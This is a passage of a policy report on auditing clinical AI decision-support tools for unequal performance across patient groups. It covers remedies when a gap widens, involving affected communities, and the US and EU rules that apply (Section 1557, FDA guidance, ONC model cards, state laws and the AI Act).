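A small clinic can still audit its care, but it should publish the range of gaps consistent with its data. With 1,000 patients, a tenth of them from the smaller group, the margin of error around a 3-point gap is about 7 points. Reporting only "no significant difference" would be accurate but would give patients almost no information about how large the gap might be.

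### Responding to a wider gap

A gap can widen because the tool harms one group or because it helps another group more. In the earlier hospital example, clinicians without the AI missed 100 diagnoses per 1,000 patients in Group A and 140 in Group B. With the AI, they miss 60 and 120. The gap has grown from 4 percentage points to 6. Withdrawing the tool would bring it back to 4, but clinicians would then miss 40 more diagnoses per 1,000 patients in Group A and 20 more in Group B. If Group B's figure had instead risen from 140 to 150, the tool would be harming the patients the audit was meant to protect, and continuing to use it for them would be much harder to defend.

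Restricting use is the quickest partial remedy. A hospital could switch the tool off for the complaints where Group B does worse and keep it for the rest. Agweyu and colleagues suggest testing other limits, such as showing advice only to supervising physicians or using the tool only for training. Patients with the excluded complaints would lose any benefit the tool gave them, and a supervisor may see the advice too late to use it. Switching the tool off for one group of patients would be cruder, since it would also deny them good advice.

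Changing the interface makes sense if the advice is equally good for everyone but clinicians follow it more often for some patients than for others. The hospital might show how a suggested disease looks on dark skin, or require clinicians to give a reason for rejecting an urgent warning. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reports a clear distinction between decision support built into clinical work and passive alerts. In one of its studies, built-in support was associated with 38% lower odds of death within 30 days among patients with pneumonia.

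More insistent alerts leave clinicians less time for other patients. In Korom's study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it, although the median was 11 minutes in both arms of the later trial. Clinicians also learn to ignore alerts when there are too many. Penda had to relax its threshold for incomplete histories because red warnings appeared too often.

Retraining is appropriate when the advice is worse for one group, but it is slow and needs good data on that group, which the original training may have lacked. A hospital that rents a proprietary model often cannot retrain it. It can rewrite the instructions, add local guidelines or switch models, as the design of AI Consult allows. Each change alters the tool, so the earlier audit no longer fully applies. Running the new version silently beside the old one would show where their advice differs before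 the new version affects any patients. During that time, patients would still receive the benefits and errors of the old version.

Withdrawing a tool immediately stops the harm it causes but also ends its benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Njeri, a Penda clinician, heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart. She said she would have missed the problem and sent the child home if the AI tool had not checked her work. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. One case isn't enough to establish that a tool is worth keeping, but every withdrawal affects patients who would have benefited as this infant did, and nobody will know who they are.

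Hospitals can make these decisions less arbitrary by setting the conditions for each response in advance. The Penda trial had an independent board that reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. An equity audit could use a similar board that can see results by group. A review that early would detect only very large gaps between groups, so the board should also read individual cases of serious harm.

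### What patients and communities can contribute

Hospitals learn of only a fraction of errors through complaints and incident reports. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during Korom's ten-week study, although the physician raters found diagnostic errors in roughly a third of the visits they reviewed. Any employee could file a report, and many came from the customer service team after a patient may have been harmed. Patients who don't speak the staff's language, or who expect nobody to believe them, are probably less likely to complain. Community organisations could collect these patients' accounts and, with permission, pass them to the auditors.

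Patients should also have a say in which harms the audit measures. Clinicians may think first of a missed heart attack, while patients with sickle cell disease may care more about how long they wait for pain relief. People with disabilities can point out that "patient declined examination" sometimes means the examination table was too high. Auditors working only from the records would count such a refusal as the patient's choice.

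The hardest decision to share is what to do when a gap widens. In the example with 60 and 120 missed diagnoses, members of Group B might prefer to keep a tool that helps them less than others, or they might insist on a deadline for fixing it. Both positions are reasonable, and Group B would bear most of the consequences. To take part properly, its members need their group's results in plain language, payment for their time, interpreters where necessary and votes on the board. If the hospital consults them only after it has chosen the harm, the groups and the threshold for withdrawal, they have very little left to decide.

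## What law and regulators require

No US federal rule requires a hospital to check whether an AI tool works equally well for different groups of patients. A European Union law comes closer, but its main duties for medical systems have not yet taken effect. Several of the US rules changed during 2026, mostly to require less.

### The federal nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a rule about decision support, 45 CFR 92.210. Its text is in *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

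The rule applies to organisations that receive HHS funds, including nearly every hospital, because nearly all of them take Medicare or Medicaid patients. It usually doesn't apply to companies that only sell software to hospitals. The rule also covers tools that don't use AI. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a law firm's summary, gives triage flowcharts as an example, so a paper checklist for breathlessness would count.

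Under the rule, a hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools. Since May 2025, it must also make "reasonable efforts" to identify any tool whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies.

The regulation does not define "reasonable efforts", but in its commentary on the 2024 rule, HHS listed what it would consider: the organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended or customised it, whether the developer had warned of possible discrimination, and whether the organisation had a process for evaluating its tools. A teaching hospital that rewrote a model's instructions would therefore have more to justify than a rural clinic that used the model as sold.

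The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, not on patient outcomes. The old kidney equation clearly qualified because it applied a multiplier to Black patients' results. The commercial algorithm that predicted costs did not use race, so its racial bias would not have triggered this duty, although the general ban might still have applied. A language model that reads a patient's whole record receives age, sex and often race, so a hospital should assume the duty covers it.

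HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces the rule, using the procedures for older civil rights laws. It investigates complaints and normally seeks a voluntary settlement first. If it finds discrimination, it can order a remedy, including for former patients, and begin the process of cutting off federal funds. A hospital can lose its case solely for failing to give OCR the information it requests.

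In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concerned gender identity. An HHS notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions. The decision support rule is not among them and remains in force.

### The disparate-impact order

A practice has a disparate impact if it applies to everyone but disadvantages one group more than others without adequate justification. The concept is useful for algorithms because it doesn't require proof that the organisation meant to discriminate, and most biased models are biased by accident.

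In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability. It directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and the attorney general to start repealing those under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. The order could not repeal a statute or change state law, and it did not amend the Section 1557 regulation.

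HHS has since gone further, with a 2026 final rule that removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulation, according to *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. The Section 1557 regulation requires hospitals to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulation, so removing a prohibition from Title VI probably removes it from Section 1557 too. Title VI does not cover sex, age or disability.

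Patients can't easily sue over unequal outcomes. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot enforce Title VI's disparate-impact regulations, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

The change matters more for some biases than for others. A model that rates a woman's case as less urgent than a man's when their notes are identical treats patients differently by sex. That is still banned, although lawyers could argue over whether a hospital discriminates if it doesn't know about the difference. The cost algorithm applied the same formula to everyone but harmed Black patients because its label was poorly chosen. That is close to a textbook case of disparate impact, and federal regulators are now unlikely to pursue a similar one. Hospitals must still identify and mitigate risks, because those duties don't depend on proof of disparate impact.

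### When the FDA treats decision support as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted decision support that meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
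- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct their judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

When software reads the notes on the breathless woman with a blood clot and lists possible diagnoses, her single oxygen reading of 92% counts as medical information. Software that analysed a continuous feed from the finger clip would be a device, because the feed would count as a pattern.

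The last condition is harder to meet. The FDA considers that clinicians facing an urgent decision are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that urgency makes them rely more on automated advice. Software for emergency diagnosis or triage would therefore usually be regulated as a device, even if the same program could go unregulated in a clinic for chronic back pain. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not explained what counts as "time-critical".

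The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition by providing a plain-language account of how they built and validated the software, what data it relied on, and what was missing or unexpected in the patient's record. The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether it represents their own patients, including by sex and ethnicity. The validation results should identify groups for whom performance is untested or highly variable. Developers may meet the condition in another way, but displaying the model's chain of thought may not be enough, because it can omit what determined the answer. A developer could also honestly disclose that it never tested the software on a particular group, but the disclosure would not protect that group.

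The third condition favours lists of options over a single directive, though the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. In the trial with radiologists, however, radiologists who saw five ranked diagnoses followed wrong advice more often than those who saw one. A format meant to leave the choice to the clinician may therefore not do so in practice.

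If the software is a medical device, the manufacturer may need FDA authorisation before selling it, and must report deaths and serious injuries afterwards. Hospitals have reporting duties too. The FDA can ask for results by patient group when it reviews a device, but no general rule requires them for every product.

The FDA has not settled how it will handle language models. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the paper contains 26 questions and is not even draft guidance. One option is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards, according to *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). That approach would protect marginalised patients only if the monitoring reported their results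 separately. After the FDA's paper came out, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### Transparency in health records

Since January 2025, makers of federally certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supply. This "model card" covers who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. It also includes measures of fairness. Developers must also manage the tool's risks.

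Both requirements end on 28 December 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the certification programme, removed them in its HTI-5 rule. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) presents the whole rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage competition.

Nonalgorithmic's blog post on the rule, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), summarises the dispute over the model cards. ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened them, that compliance discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public commenters opposed removing the cards. Some replied that the cards were mainly for the hospital committees that choose and oversee software, not for doctors at the bedside.

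The commenters have the stronger argument. Many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device rules, and Section 1557 puts the duty on the hospital, which often knows little about how the developer built the tool. The model card supplied some of that information. From 28 December, a hospital that wants it will have to negotiate for it in the contract, and a small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get it.

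### State laws

Federal law allows states to set stricter protections against discrimination, and the Section 1557 regulation explicitly preserves them. New Jersey adopted its own disparate-impact rules in December 2025. By contrast, Texas's general AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove that intent.

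Most state laws aimed at clinical AI concern disclosure and human review. Texas requires health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment, by the date of the service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible. Doctors there who use AI for diagnosis must also review the records it creates. California requires AI-generated messages about a patient's health to carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Such notices may help patients ask questions, but patients still can't tell from them whether the AI works worse for people like themselves.

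### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include medical device software that an outside body must assess before sale, as EU device law requires for most diagnostic software. The Act separately lists emergency patient triage systems as high-risk.

Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination. Their technical documentation must state the system's accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant for. They must design the system so that a person can oversee it and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. They must also monitor its performance after sale.

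Hospitals must also follow the developer's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Before using a triage system on the high-risk list, a public hospital must assess which groups the system could harm and how. This assessment is not required for software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

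These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for listed systems such as triage tools, and on 2 August 2027 for medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The European Commission has also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the duties would not apply to them directly. EU device law already requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence and monitor their products.

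| Rule | Testing by patient group | Monitoring after deployment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule | Not specifically | Continuing search for risky tools, but no set measurements | No |
| FDA, exempt software | Recommends describing results for subgroups | No | No |
| FDA, devices | Depends on the product | Reports of deaths and serious injuries | Summaries of many authorisations |
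| Health record criteria, until 28 December 2026 | Disclosure of fairness measures | Risk management by the developer | Mainly to users |
| Texas and California laws on clinical AI | No | No | Notice to patients |
| EU AI Act, once in force | Yes, by the developer | Yes, by developer and hospital | Public register for listed systems such as triage |

### Arguments over stricter duties

Opponents of stricter duties worry about delay. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a poorly calibrated framework could keep useful tools from patients, discourage investment or cede the market to foreign competitors. The trials in Nairobi, where clinicians with an AI tool made fewer diagnostic errors, lend some support to the first concern. If such a tool arrives a year late, patients go without its benefits for that year, and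 those with the least access to doctors may lose most. Paperwork also costs money, and HHS estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion.

One argument for stricter duties on developers is that they can find problems that most hospitals can't. Few hospitals have enough patients to detect a change in the outcome gap between patient groups, but a developer with hundreds of customers could pool their results. Without a legal duty, a developer has little commercial reason to look for a gap that might deter buyers.

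Monitoring can also reveal errors that nobody expected. Nonalgorithmic discusses a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians who reviewed the requests raised that figure to 84%, reversing more than half of the decisions not to approve. The public learned of this only because the government kept records and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain them. Approving payment is a different task from diagnosis, but an unmonitored diagnostic tool could be wrong as often without anyone noticing.

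Supporters of regulation disagree about who should be accountable. Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That makes sense for testing the model itself, but less sense for local errors that a developer may never see, such as doctors following good advice less often for patients with dark skin. The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

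### One hospital's duties

Suppose a hospital in Texas with 300 beds and many Medicare patients buys a reasoning model in January 2027. The model will read emergency department notes and suggest diagnoses and triage levels. The hospital would be wise to demand the 31 model-card facts in its contract, test the model on its own patients and compare missed diagnoses between groups, but no federal rule specifically requires any of this. It must do the following:

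1. **Identify the risk.** Record that the model takes in age, sex and possibly race, and keep checking for new uses that do.
2. **Reduce the risk.** Make reasonable efforts to prevent discrimination, and keep evidence of them in case OCR asks. Swap tests before launch and a review of complaints would be sensible evidence.
3. **Handle complaints.** Have a coordinator for Section 1557 and a grievance procedure, as organisations with 15 or more employees must.
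4. **Settle the model's status with the vendor.** Emergency triage is urgent, so the software is probably a device. The duty to obtain any FDA authorisation is the vendor's, but a hospital that substantially modifies the product or builds its own may take on a manufacturer's duties.
5. **Report serious harm.** If the model is a device, report any death it may have caused or contributed to, to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and any serious injury to the manufacturer.
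6. **Tell patients.** Disclose the use of AI by the date of treatment or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible.
7. **Review the output.** Make sure that doctors check any record the model creates.
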